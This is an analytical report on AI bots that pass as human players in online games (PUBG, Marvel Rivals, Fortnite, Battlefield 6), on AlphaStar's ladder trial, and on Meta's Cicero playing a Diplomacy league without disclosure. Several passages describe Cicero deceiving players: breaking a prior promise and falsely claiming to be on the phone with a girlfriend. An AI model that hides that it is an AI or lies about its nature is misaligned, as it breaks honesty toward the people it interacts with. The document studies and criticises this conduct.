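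Even the 39% depends on a doubtful measure. The game's data don't record players' beliefs, so the researchers used performance measures instead, with elimination distance standing for self-efficacy and assists (damage to an opponent whom a teammate then finishes off) for team responsibility. A bot that ignores cover is easier to hit from far away, so a player's average distance could rise with no change in confidence. The researchers avoided kill counts in their main analysis partly because beating bots takes little skill, and the same objection seems to apply to distance.

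They also interviewed ten players, who all said they would be more inclined to keep playing after several matches with eliminations than after several without. This is plausible, but the question did not distinguish between eliminating people and eliminating bots, the distinction that matters for disclosure.

### The case for withholding labels

A beginner who dies early in five matches in a row will probably quit without learning anything if the game has no bots. Bots let that player win a few fights and keep playing long enough to practise, and the player may then feel ready to join friends. Labelling each bot could spoil this because, as Yang told George Mason University, beating an AI that is "obviously artificial" may feel like less of an achievement.

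It is also hard to name anyone to whom the publisher lied. It announced the bots, gave its reasons, admitted that they would imitate people, and kept them out of Ranked. Someone who knows all this and enters a normal match has accepted some uncertainty, much as people do when they sit down to a party game with secret roles. Papaya's customers asked a direct question about bots and got a false answer. (Whether PUBG's kind of notice would satisfy the European Union's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI is a separate question.)

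The study gives this policy some further support. The researchers considered whether the bots would backfire, since players who knew that any victim might be a bot could discount all their wins, but play still increased. A studio can apparently announce its bots and keep much of the benefit, so wanting to encourage beginners is a weak reason for complete secrecy.

### Does the benefit need the secret?

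A company can profit from a false belief without making false statements. According to the online appendices, players often mistake bots for humans. George Mason University describes the solution as working "as long as the humans are none the wiser". If that is right, the policy works best on people who missed the announcement or have stopped thinking about it. Because the bots were weak, these players also somewhat overestimate the skill behind their wins. They may gain that skill with practice, but the publisher has still encouraged a mistake it could easily correct.

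The interviews suggest that players may not need to mistake bots for humans to find them encouraging. One player liked to enter matches with bots to regain confidence after a losing streak. Another felt more relaxed in them, "knowing that the AI players are generally less challenging than human players". Players could also look up the bots afterwards, and playing time still rose. Labels might help some beginners, who would know that no human was judging them when they lost to a bot. The researchers dismiss fear of judgement as an explanation for their results because players could not tell whether a human or a bot had beaten them.

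The ten interviews and the data on 3,798 players can't show how labelling bots affects players, because every comparison is between unlabelled bots and no bots. To find out, KRAFTON would have to give one group of newcomers labelled bots and another group the same bots without labels. A third group could see a list of the bots after each match. If the labelled group kept playing for just as long as the unlabelled group, the main argument for withholding labels would fail. If it left sooner, KRAFTON would have to defend the policy knowing that it depends on players not knowing which opponents are bots.

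KRAFTON's financial interest in longer play is a reason to want that experiment. PUBG's page on Steam, the PC games store, advertises optional in-game purchases, so people who stay longer have more chances to spend. Łysoń (2026), in *Wpuścili boty między graczy. Wynik zaskoczył nawet badaczy*, compares the easy wins to the small payouts that keep people at slot machines, but points out that the players also spent more time with friends. That is a fair counterpoint, though the researchers inferred friendship from how often two people teamed up. They measured how much people played, but did not survey the whole sample on whether they enjoyed it more or would have agreed to the arrangement.

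The publisher could also disclose more without labelling anyone during play. It could show the number of bots at the start of each match, which would have warned console players about the matches with 80% bots. It could mark the bots in the results screen, so that people don't have to search their records. It could also offer a casual mode without bots, at least when enough people are queueing. Ranked matches are human-only, but one interviewee avoided playing them with friends because every player's performance affected the team's rank.

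### PUBG Ally

By contrast, KRAFTON makes it clear to players that PUBG Ally, the talking teammate it developed with NVIDIA, is an AI. In October 2025 KRAFTON said that it would refine Ally using players' feedback before introducing it fully. The public test ran from June 17 to July 1, 2026, in a mode called Ally Duo, according to tbreak's *PUBG’s New AI Teammate Is Live*. Each player entered alone and was paired with an AI partner named Ella.

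Opponents also had notice that they would face AI companions. TechRadar explains that players faced other pairs of one human and one AI. AllThings.How gives the limit as 64 participants, counting people, AI companions and ordinary bots, and reports that voice chat with the rest of the lobby was off. Since every person brought an Ella, at most 32 of the 64 could be human. This notice is more informative than the one for normal matches, because players can learn from it that at least half of the participants are software. It doesn't identify them, though, and NVIDIA's announcement mentions no mark that would let an opponent tell Ella from her human partner.

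KRAFTON risks little by disclosing that Ally is an AI, since players chose the mode to try an AI teammate. Ordinary bots are designed to lose while seeming human, so Ally's popularity or unpopularity would be weak evidence of how players would react to labelled opponents.

The two products may not stay separate. Two weeks after the test, Ally was still in development. *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"* (곽, 2026) reports a talk by Seong Jun-sik, who leads KRAFTON's AI research for games. Seong said that players dislike bots that are too good, and that the aim is a humanlike character people want to team up with. The team is considering versions ranging from a simple substitute when no one else is available to a partner as skilled as a person. In 2020 the publisher promised never to put bots in human squads. If KRAFTON drops that rule and lets Ally fill an empty place, people could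 spend a whole match talking to a teammate without knowing that it is software. A general notice from years earlier would do little to prevent this.

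## Bots that players discovered for themselves in Marvel Rivals

Unlike PUBG's players, who had an announcement, players of Marvel Rivals had to work out for themselves that some of their opponents were software. The Chinese publisher NetEase released the game, a free shooter in which two teams of six play as superheroes, in December 2024. Push Square reported that it had over 20 million players after two weeks. Before the end of December, players were accusing NetEase of secretly adding bots to matches to make people who kept losing feel better.

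### How players found the bots

Such accusations are common and often wrong, because a human who plays badly can look like a bot. A Reddit user called ciaranxy therefore spent more than a week testing for bots, and Co (2024) lists the results in *Marvel Rivals Bots Are Snuck in by NetEase in Quick Match*. Bots appeared only in Quickplay, the casual mode, and never in Competitive. After two losses in a row, a player's next match was very likely to contain them. These matches had four humans and two bots against six bots, and anyone who left early received a penalty.

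Ciaranxy also found two signs in the account details. Every bot was at account level 1, where a newcomer starts. The bots' profiles read "restricted access", whereas a profile hidden by a human reads "limited access". This wording labelled each bot for players who knew the difference, though NetEase presumably did not intend it as a notice.

In PC Gamer's *Evidence mounts that Marvel Rivals stealthily places losing players in bot matches*, staff writer Morgan Park tried to repeat the result. Park first checked some ordinary matches and found no restricted profiles or level 1 accounts. Park then lost three times in a row. The match after the second loss still seemed to be all human, but in the match after the third, all six opponents had restricted profiles and at least four were level 1. They had names like "DieForMe", and none was playing on a console. One opponent, supposedly a beginner,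 pulled Park out of the air in mid-swing but then barely attacked.

This is better evidence than the usual complaint, because ciaranxy had published the signs beforehand and Park had checked that they were absent from normal matches. But it covers only one losing streak, so it gives little evidence of how often losses lead to bots. Park (2025) later wrote in *Games that try to sneak bots into multiplayer matches are automatically trash* that two losses are enough to lead to a bot match, which goes beyond what Park tested.

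Other players studied how the bots moved. A blogger at Gideon's Gaming became suspicious after going from heavy defeats to a match with 28 kills and no deaths. Marvel Rivals lets people replay a match from any participant's viewpoint, and the replays showed jerky movement and crosshairs that snapped onto targets.

If ciaranxy's description is right, a player who recognises one of these matches knows that all six opponents are bots. Identifying the bots on the player's own team is harder, because only two of the five teammates are bots.

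### The clues change

Some of these signs did not last. Bevan, in *Marvel Rivals Hasn't Got Rid Of Bot Players*, describes a player's video from the game's third season, in 2025, in which apparent bots wandered around before the round, attacked near a teammate and sprayed images on the scenery, as bored humans do. About a year after release, Robertson, in *Marvel Rivals Players Are Furious Over "Deceitful" Attempts To Make Bot Matches*, listed newer clues: default costumes, blank nameplates, and a team that always had two characters in each of the three roles. Robertson thinks NetEase was trying to make the bots less noticeable. That is plausible, although NetEase might have wanted better bots anyway for its separate mode against AI.

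Around the start of 2026, players reported that a single loss was now enough to put them in a match with bots. FRVR's *Marvel Rivals' bot problem is getting worse* reports that players had spent months asking for a way to opt out. Pekmic's *Marvel Rivals has ruined its core mode due to ghost lobbies* mentions a player who met bots even after a win. Both articles rely on Reddit posts, possibly the same one, so they may not be independent evidence of a change.

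### What NetEase has confirmed

NetEase did not answer Co's questions in December 2024, and a year later, according to Robertson, it had neither acknowledged nor denied the Quickplay bots. Reports from players and journalists are numerous and consistent enough that the bots' existence is hardly in doubt. The link to losing streaks is likely but less certain. Nobody outside NetEase knows the exact rule, and the company's motive can only be inferred.

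NetEase openly punishes people who leave matches. *Stricter Penalties for Inactivity, Throwing, and Leaving Matches Early* (2026), its notice of September 17, justifies tougher treatment by the burden on teammates "who are still fighting hard to win". That is a good reason when 12 people are playing, but a weaker one in the kind of match ciaranxy described, where a player who leaves abandons three people against a team that usually loses. If the penalties still apply there, a player who spots the bots cannot leave without being punished.

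### Bots under friends' names

In 2025 a player using the name Maleficent_Roll3450 entered a match and saw a friend on the player list. The friend had not been online for ages, so the player kept writing to them throughout the match and wondered why they did not reply. In PC Gamer's *'I kept trying to talk to them'*, the player describes being "excited for no reason" and learning afterwards that the "friend" was a bot and that the real person had been offline for months.

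This happened in the mode against AI, where the player expected the other team to be bots. PC Gamer infers that Quickplay bots might borrow names too, but gives no example. VideoGamer's *Your Marvel Rivals friends are probably bots* quotes a second player who had already assumed that bots used real players' names, because some of the names were so obscene.

A bot with an invented name makes a player falsely believe that a person is there. A bot with a friend's name also makes the player think that this friend is online, has chosen to play and is ignoring them. Neither the player nor the friend agreed to this, and others may blame the friend for the bot's bad play.

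Borrowed names also make a general notice less useful. A player who knows how many participants are bots can normally rule out a friend as one of them. If bots can use friends' names, the player may be wrong about the name they trust most. The player can still ask the friend outside the game, but people seldom think to do so.

The racing series Forza also fills races with AI drivers named after the player's friends and modeled on how those friends drive. VideoGamer considers this acceptable because Forza tells players beforehand. A player who knows this may enjoy racing against an imitation of a friend, and won't feel snubbed when it doesn't respond.

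### Korona:Nemesis and the imitation of one player

The bot in Maleficent_Roll3450's match had a friend's name, but there is no sign that it copied the friend's way of playing. In *Bot or not?*, Pfau, Smeddinck and colleagues (2020), a team led from the University of Bremen, tried copying both. When someone drops out of an online match, many games substitute a scripted bot, which often plays much worse. The team wanted a better substitute, so they trained an agent on the missing person's own decisions.

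Researchers built Korona:Nemesis, a four-player fighting game similar to an elaborate version of rock-paper-scissors. Players attack with seven elements, such as fire, water and steel, each of which beats some of the others. After every round, a small neural network learned from a record of one player's actions and the situations in which they were taken. It took 24 facts about the current state of play and produced a probability for each of nine actions. Training took about two seconds on average. On records held back for testing, the networks predicted 82% of players' actions.

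*Deep Player Behavior Modeling* (Pfau, 2021), a dissertation that reprints the paper, gives the full design. The researchers released the game free on Steam, ran the study for four weeks and told players about it only after they had played. Of the 1,397 people who downloaded the game, 312 supplied complete records and answers, from 206 sessions. A match had 20 rounds. At a random point between rounds 5 and 15, the software replaced one player with an agent that kept the same name, appearance and score. Nobody had really disconnected, and the replaced player continued in a copy of the match where substitutes had taken over from the other three.

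After two minutes, scripted bots filled any places that were still empty. They also stood in for trained agents that were not ready, and they chose their elements at random. Scripted bots and trained agents followed the same hand-written rules for moving around the screen, so players could tell them apart only by decisions such as which element to use. After the match, players judged which of the others had been human.

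| Actual participant | Judged human | Judged a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 68 (87.2%) | 10 (12.8%) |
| Trained agent | 53 (85.5%) | 9 (14.5%) |
| Scripted bot | 75 (32.8%) | 154 (67.2%) |

Players recognised two-thirds of the scripted bots but hardly any trained agents. At these rates, if half the participants in a match were scripted bots, a player who accused another of being a bot would be right about 84% of the time. If half were trained agents instead, the accusation would be right 53% of the time, little better than chance.

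Pfau calls the trained agents indistinguishable from humans, which is a little too strong. The study had only 62 judgements of trained agents and 78 of humans, so even if the judgements were independent, players could be up to about 13 percentage points more likely to call a real human "human" than an agent. The game was also fast and its movement simple. An agent in Marvel Rivals would have to imitate aiming, positioning and teamwork as well.

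Of the few players who gave a clear reason for noticing a swap, three were talking to a friend in the same session. The swap put the two friends in different copies of the match, so what one described no longer matched what the other saw. None of the few noticed the swap because of how the agent played. Conversation also exposed the bot in Marvel Rivals, but the only clue was its puzzling silence.

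People also overestimate how well they can spot a bot. In a pilot with seven participants, four failed to notice the substitute bot and three mistook a human for a bot, yet they said that bots are usually recognizable by their bad or predictable play. These cues will become less reliable as studios replace scripts with trained agents, so relying on players to detect bots is a poor alternative to disclosure.

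### Fortnite's and Battlefield 6's filler bots

When Epic Games announced Fortnite's bots in 2019, it wrote that they would "help provide a better path for players to grow in skill". In a later question-and-answer post, Epic ruled out bots as squad members for the time being and said it wanted to see "how far we can push our Bots". Players do not go on to watch a bot that defeats them, so anyone shown a different participant could guess that a bot had beaten them.

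Players found another clue by pooling their records. Park reports that in 2021 the Reddit user raz-friman analysed names from over 10,000 Fortnite matches and found dozens that kept recurring, such as "BadDuck51", which would have looked ordinary in a single match.

Epic does not publish how many bots a match contains, so the available figures are outsiders' estimates. Park names no source for the claim that bots can make up as much as 90% of a Fortnite match, but says friends who play find it about right. Engadget's *OG Fortnite may have as many as 92 bots per match* reports a similar figure from AllyJax, who publishes leaks about the game. AllyJax used a tool that counts the humans in a match and concluded that the minimum number of humans had fallen from 25 to 8 of the 100 places. That figure is a minimum, not an average, and applied only to Fortnite OG, a mode with the original map. HotHardware's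 *Fortnite OG Has A Major Bot Problem And Gamers Are Ticked Off* quotes an estimate by the account osirion_gg of 90 bots in matches for the least skilled players and 10 for the most skilled, which would mean that the 90% figure describes only beginners' matches in that mode.

The counts for the main game are lower. Berlik (2026) reports in *Epic ma problemy?* that a fan called Au5la found 58 to 65 humans in a typical match in earlier seasons and as few as 25 in some matches after a new season began in August 2026. Epic has not confirmed these figures.

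*Data miners expose Fortnite bot-free mode actually contains dozens of AI opponents* (Spilled, 2025) reports that data miners found up to 60 bots in Fortnite's OG Expert mode, which players had chosen in order to avoid bots. The bots were gone by July 31, 2025, after complaints. If accurate, this report is more damaging than any of these percentages, because players who believe a mode is human-only have less reason to look for bots there than players who have had no notice at all.

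DICE, the studio behind Battlefield 6, mainly uses bots to get matches started. Before release, its development director Anna Narrevi said that bots would fill servers short of people, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Battlefield 6 will use bots to fill underpopulated servers*. A statement of August 7, 2025 that seemed to limit bots to "Training Grounds" playlists applied only to the public test version. Someone who read only the headline of Game8's *Battlefield 6 AI Bots to be Limited to "Training Grounds" Playlists* could have expected the finished game to have no bots outside those playlists.

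Sirland explained this system on November 5, 2025. MP1st's *DICE Finally Explains Why Battlefield 6 Is Filled With AI Bots* reproduces the explanation at length and says bots fill the empty places after roughly three minutes. With about 24 places on each side, the first person to arrive may start among 47 bots. If that person leaves, the next arrival also finds only bots, which is why Sirland asked players to "stick it out". FRVR's *Battlefield 6 lead says the game's frequent bots stop you waiting* quotes Sirland as saying that "bots are only there to seed servers so they start".

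Players who disputed this account said that the system kept opening new servers without filling the existing ones. MP1st's *DICE Finally Acknowledges There Are "Issues" With Bots Invading Battlefield 6 Matchmaking* reports that Sirland later acknowledged problems, so these players seem to have been at least partly right. Even an honest description of how a system should work can mislead players if the system works differently in practice.

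Some Battlefield 6 modes keep bots in matches by design. In *Battlefield 6 Producer Issues Statement on Bots*, Beistad describes one of them, Casual Breakthrough, which has only eight human players across both teams. According to a news story reposted on the forum Sameteem, the in-game description of a similar beginners' mode states that the bots will remain. Players see this notice when they choose a mode, so it is more likely to reach them than a blog post or a producer's replies on social media.

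### Whether a hidden easy win is worth having

Park calls hidden bots "dishonest, patronizing" and bad game design. They are dishonest because their realistic names lead players to think they are human. Park finds it patronizing for a studio to decide that adults who have lost a few games need a staged victory. A staged victory also means less than a real one. GGRecon's *Fortnite players have had it with the game's bot problem* quotes one player who would "rather lose to actual players than get a free win against AI".

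Players can also pick up bad habits from hidden bots. Park's friends assume that anyone shooting at them in Fortnite is a bot and keep collecting equipment, which often gets them killed when the attacker is human. This is some evidence against Epic's claim that bots help people improve.

NetEase has not publicly defended its bots, but some players like them. Two readers who commented on Co's article thought that casual players deserved an occasional easy match, and one added that hiding the bots preserves the experience. A reader of Push Square welcomed the chance to practise new characters. The research on PUBG suggests that easy opponents keep people playing, although it did not compare labelled bots with unlabelled ones.

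The other common defence of the bots is that they shorten queues. Dexerto's *Marvel Rivals player proves devs snuck bots into Quickplay matches* quotes a player who says NetEase has long used bots for this purpose. This doesn't explain the early reports well, because the game had millions of players and a shortage of opponents would have affected winners as much as losers. It may be a better explanation now, since FRVR reports that the number of PC players has fallen by around 85% since launch.

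Neither defence requires secrecy. NetEase could offer players a match against bots after three losses and let them decline. According to Co, even ciaranxy objected less to the bots than to having no choice about them.

### What individual labels would change

Several big shooters already label their bots. Park lists Rainbow Six Siege, Halo Infinite, Battlefield 2042, Counter-Strike 2 and Call of Duty.

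Labels would have the largest effect in Marvel Rivals. With "AI" over all six opponents, a player would know from the first minute that the match was practice. Players would probably take much less comfort from winning and would no longer get a false impression of their ability. Many would want to leave, so NetEase would have to drop the penalty for leaving such matches or ask for consent beforehand. With a label, Maleficent_Roll3450 would also have known straight away that the friend was not there. The friend would still need a way to stop NetEase from using their name.

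Labeling bots in Fortnite would change players' tactics as well as their beliefs. A player under fire from two squads could ignore the bots and deal with the people, or hunt the bots for easy eliminations. Everyone would have the same information, but Epic could reasonably object that the game would be different. Epic could avoid this problem by marking the bots after the match, so that winners would learn how many humans they had outlasted.

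DICE has the least to lose from labeling its bots, because they can fill empty slots without being mistaken for people. Labels might also make players more patient. A player who joined a match with 47 labeled bots could see whether people were replacing them, and stop waiting if they weren't.

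## Research agents that played the public anonymously

Researchers built a small game, Korona:Nemesis, to test whether players would notice a substitute. Two large AI laboratories instead sent agents into games that people were already playing. In 2019 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind entered AlphaStar in the public rankings of StarCraft II, a strategy game. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, entered its agent Cicero in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Both companies wanted to measure how good their agents were and decided that opponents should not know when they were facing one. Only DeepMind's opponents had agreed to this in advance.

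### AlphaStar on the StarCraft II ladder

In a standard StarCraft II match, two players each build a base and an army and try to destroy the other's. DeepMind first tested AlphaStar against people who knew they were playing an AI. In December 2018, it won all ten games of two laboratory series against the professionals Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. According to Scientific American, critics called the matches unfair because AlphaStar had superhuman speed and precision. DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act and how much of the map it could see at once, then looked for a wider range of opponents on the ladder, the ranking system that pairs players of similar strength.

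In July 2019, Blizzard announced in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that AlphaStar would play a small number of ranked StarCraft II games in Europe under an anonymous account. Players could opt in to facing it through a pop-up window in the game, and could change their choice at any time. Blizzard would not reveal when or how often AlphaStar played. A loss to AlphaStar would lower a player's rating like any other loss, and DeepMind would use recordings of the games in its research.

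DeepMind wanted opponents to use "their usual mix of strategies". Someone who knows the opponent is software may abandon a reliable opening for a strange one in the hope of confusing it. The agent's results then measure how well it handles such attempts, and its rating is no longer comparable with the ratings of humans, who face ordinary play.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that most players opted in. AlphaStar played only against those who had. The team tested three versions of the agent with each of the game's three races (sides with different units), in about 360 games total. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players. Even if only just over half of them opted in, AlphaStar met fewer than 1% of those who agreed. A typical participant therefore had little reason to suspect any particular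 opponent, so DeepMind could ask for consent without greatly changing how people played. The chance of meeting AlphaStar was presumably higher near the top of the ladder, where there are fewer possible opponents.

Even so, the secret did not hold. The middle version lost its anonymity after 50 games, and DeepMind stopped testing it while its rating was still rising. For the final version, the team spread the games over several accounts with random starting ratings. This made AlphaStar harder to identify, but it also meant that the team could not simply read the result off the ladder. It had to estimate the rating from wins and losses, using Blizzard's formula for the chance that a player rated *r* beats one rated *s*:

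P(win) ≈ Φ((*r* − *s*) / 568)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a player 568 points ahead should win about 84% of the time. The team chose the rating that best fitted AlphaStar's results. As a check, it applied the same method to 200 of Wünsch's matches and got 6,334, compared with a ladder rating of 6,336.

The final version's ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind (2019) published the results on October 30 and released recordings of all the games. Participants could search the recordings for their own matches, but Blizzard's notice had not promised to tell them individually that they had played the AI.

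The opt-in had drawbacks. People who volunteer to face an AI may differ from those who refuse, though this matters less when most people volunteer. Some participants probably also lost rating points unfairly, because the first two versions started on unranked accounts and some early opponents must have faced an agent far better than its rating suggested. However, they had been warned that such losses would count.

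Anonymity also limited what DeepMind could learn. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. For a studio that wants to keep an agent in its game for years, that performance may matter more than a rating earned against opponents who didn't know it was an AI.

### Cicero in the Diplomacy league

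Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power. Every turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their moves simultaneously. Players usually need help from others to advance, but no promise is binding. An agent therefore has to persuade people as well as choose good moves.

Meta used webDiplomacy, a site for playing Diplomacy online. Its users had some experience of learning about research agents only after the agents had played. CptMike (2020), in *Paper about webdiplomacy bots*, told the site's forum about an article whose author claimed that an agent had ranked 23rd among 1,128 human players there. CptMike did not remember any such challenge.

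Cicero combined a planning program, which chose moves, with a language model that Meta trained on about 12.9 million messages from human games. It played 40 games against 82 people between August 19 and October 13, 2022. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report that it averaged 25.8% of the available score, against 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and it won an eight-game tournament within the league.

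webDiplomacy did tell users that it had taken part in AI research and that certain game modes let them play against AI agents. This was a general notice, but a potentially misleading one, since a player could reasonably conclude that games outside those modes were all human. Nobody told the league's players that an AI was in their games, and they could not opt in or out. Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* places the disclosure after the game ended, but according to Bakhtin and colleagues it came only when the research was over. Someone who met Cicero on the first day thus waited at least eight weeks to find out.

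The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) lists how many games each person played with Cicero. Two people played 11 games each, or about 20 hours at the league's average of 1.8 hours per game. They had no reason to think that this opponent, and sometimes ally, was software.

### Why Meta kept it secret

The supplement gives two reasons. Meta wanted to see how well Cicero could pass as human, and it expected that disclosure would make it harder to evaluate the agent fairly. In Diplomacy, six people who identify the AI can ally against it, and it will probably lose however well it plays, whereas an opponent in a two-player game can only play differently against it. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, several players said they had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it.

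Yet Meta had also run a successful test with more disclosure. In a reply to the blogger Zvi, a member of its team described a 200-game tournament, also without dialogue, in which players knew that one participant in every game was a bot. Meta's agent Diplodocus still came first. Players could not easily tell which of their six opponents was the bot, so they could not reliably gang up on it.

Conversation would have made the bot much easier to find. Popular Science reports that Meta's team knew Cicero was not ready to withstand questions designed to expose it. If players had known that one of the seven was a bot, they could have spent the negotiations interrogating each other. That risk is a good reason not to copy the Diplodocus tournament exactly, but Cicero's weakness under questioning also makes its success at passing as human less impressive. No message during a game indicated that anyone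 suspected an AI, and only one player voiced a suspicion afterwards, but players had five minutes per turn and no particular reason to check.

Secrecy may also have raised Cicero's score. *On the Diplomacy AI* argues that a hidden bot can keep pursuing its own interests after a betrayal without other players learning that it behaves this way. A betrayed human may spend the rest of the game taking revenge, which makes others hesitate to attack. If players knew that Cicero would not retaliate out of anger, they could betray it more safely. Disclosure might therefore have lowered its score even without any prejudice against AI. The 25.8% is a fair measure of how Cicero did when players assumed it was human, but it is weak evidence of how it would do in a league that labelled it as an AI.

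In a later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), people played with Cicero and marked messages they thought were deceptive. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that over 24 games and about 200 hours, Cicero's victories came more from strategy than from communication, where it still lagged behind humans. This finding doesn't show that Meta could have done without secrecy, since good strategy would not have protected an openly labelled Cicero from six hostile players.

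### Lying in the game and lying about being human

AlphaStar could mislead opponents only through its moves. Cicero sent them about 130 messages per game, and some were false.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. Cicero then promised to help England defend that sea, and once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues had described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Its messages were supposed to match the moves it was planning, so a promise could be sincere when sent and broken after a change of plan. But Park and colleagues point out that a change of plan can't explain this case, because Cicero made the agreement with Germany before the promise to England.

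This is a serious objection to Meta's description of Cicero, but a weak one to how Cicero treated England. Diplomacy players know that others may lie about their plans, and they accept this risk by joining the game. They can compare a promise with the position on the board, ask a third player, or lie themselves.

The same survey reports a different kind of falsehood. Cicero once went offline for ten minutes because its computers failed, and when it returned, a human player asked where it had been. Cicero replied, "I am on the phone with my [girlfriend]". The survey cites Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's developers, for the exchange but does not establish that it happened in the league, so the player may have been someone in an earlier test.

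Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have increased the player's trust. But Cicero may have said it simply because Meta had trained the model to imitate human players, who often chat about their lives. The supplement lists invented remarks about personal life as a known problem and describes a filter of roughly 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", meant to reduce them. So there is little reason to think that Cicero invented a girlfriend to gain an advantage. Still, the player received a false answer, and Meta was responsible for the system that sent it.

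The player also could not guard against the excuse in the way England could guard against the promise. Nothing on the board could show that the girlfriend did not exist, and the rules gave the player no reason to doubt that an opponent was a person. A human player who falsely claims to have been on the phone does little wrong, and the lie does not mislead anyone about whether they are playing against a person. One useful test is whether the deceived player, on learning the truth, would consider the deception a good move. England's player might well admire the trap in the North Sea, but would be less likely to admire the lie about the girlfriend.

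Meta could have prevented much of this without revealing which player was Cicero, for example by blocking claims to a human life more thoroughly and having Cicero decline all personal questions. Silence about being an AI would still have misled people who assumed that everyone was human, but Cicero would not have actively strengthened that belief. If someone had asked directly whether it was human, Meta would have had to choose between a truthful answer, which would have ended the blind test, and an evasion, which would probably have revealed that Cicero was an AI.

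### What asking first would have cost

DeepMind's opt-in method does not transfer easily to Diplomacy, because everyone at the table has to agree. If 60% of players opt in, a random StarCraft II opponent is eligible 60% of the time, but the chance that six random Diplomacy opponents have all opted in is 0.6⁶, or under 5%. Meta would have had to assemble tables of volunteers, which is slow in a league with fewer than 100 people.

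Meta could instead have set up a special league whose players agreed, on joining, that some games might include an AI. If one game in four did, each opponent would have about a 4% chance of being the AI (1/4 × 1/6), compared with 17% in a tournament like the one Diplodocus won, so players would have less reason to try to identify it. But 40 games with Cicero would then require 120 games without it, although a busy league would play many of those anyway. Some players would still ask questions to check whether an opponent was the AI. Meta could have banned such questions, which would have protected the measurement of playing strength but spoiled the test of whether Cicero could pass as human.

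This experiment would have been slower and somewhat less realistic, but probably still useful. Meta's case for secrecy is therefore stronger for its first aim, passing as human among people who suspect nothing, than for its second, measuring how well Cicero played. Laboratory experiments on labels have directly tested how much people change their behaviour when they know an AI is present.

Meta relied on debriefing, telling all participants the truth afterwards. It also gave them ways to contact the researchers and asked for consent to publish their conversations. Participants could refuse to have their conversations published, but they had no control over their participation. The published statistics cover all 82 opponents, and debriefing could not restore the hours they had played or any tournament places they had lost to Cicero.

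Debriefing itself can also be unpleasant. In *Navigating the design of simulated exercising peers*, a study of software companions for exercise, participants in three of four discussion groups worried that they wouldn't be able to tell such a companion from a human. According to the study, people who discover that a teammate or challenger is an AI may feel tricked or feel that their goals were meaningless. The participants were imagining the situation, so the study only suggests how Cicero's opponents might feel. Still, someone who has spent weeks building a reputation in a league has more reason to feel this way than someone who agreed to play AlphaStar by clicking a button.

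### Agents among the public in 2025 and 2026

Some newer agents have played the public openly. Sony's Sophy races under its own name, and players who entered PUBG's Ally Duo mode in June 2026 had chosen to play with an AI. Such tests don't deceive anyone, but they mostly measure how an agent performs with people who are curious about it.

Jaxcalibur, the hobbyist's Pokémon program, is closer to AlphaStar because it competed for rank on a public ladder. Its opponents may have had other information, but its developer's forum post came after it had reached first place, too late to inform those who had already lost to it. DeepMind needed Blizzard's cooperation to run its trial, and Blizzard could ask players for consent on its behalf, but a hobbyist with a capable agent may not need anyone's cooperation. The register that Smogon adopted in October would at least let the site's administrators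 see which accounts are bots, and an opt-in button like Blizzard's would let the other players decide whether to face them. A similar trial in Europe would raise the question of how far the AI Act's research exclusion covers games with the public.

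## Experiments on what an AI label does to trust and cooperation

DeepMind and Meta kept their agents anonymous because they expected people to play differently against a known AI. Researchers can measure this difference in the laboratory by changing a partner's label while keeping its behavior the same. Most of these experiments use simple games played for small sums of money. The games are very different from Fortnite, but they involve choices that also come up in a squad or a virtual town, such as whether to trust a stranger or share with a group.

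### Bots that did better when they passed as human

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the cooperator gets 1. A player scores more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators would. When the same pair plays many rounds, cooperation becomes worthwhile because each can punish the other later. Over 50 rounds, two players who always cooperate would get 250 points each, and two who always defect would get 150 each.

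In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with a single partner. About half played with a human and the rest with a bot running S++, an algorithm that learns during the game, rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite, so they could separate the effects of the bot's behaviour from those of people's beliefs about their partner.

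Ignoring the labels, people cooperated slightly more with the bots (46% of the time) than with humans (41%). But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. Bots that passed as human therefore got more cooperation than real humans, but lost that advantage when they were labeled honestly.

The label made no statistically significant difference in round 1, but by rounds 2 and 3 people were cooperating less with supposed bots than with supposed humans, even when the partners had made the same moves. The design of S++ may then have reduced cooperation further. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff, which falls when its partner defects. As the estimate falls, the algorithm becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. People defected more against honestly labelled bots, so those bots' estimates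 fell further. Over time, a labelled bot probably became a somewhat worse partner than an unlabelled one, which may account for part of the ten-point difference.

The researchers also tried a gentler disclosure, telling 190 people that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as a human. It made practically no difference.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues pointed out that a bot cannot ask someone for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. They concluded that people would have to agree on a policy in advance. AlphaStar's opt-in, in the same year, was a small working example of such a policy.

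### A label with no bot behind it

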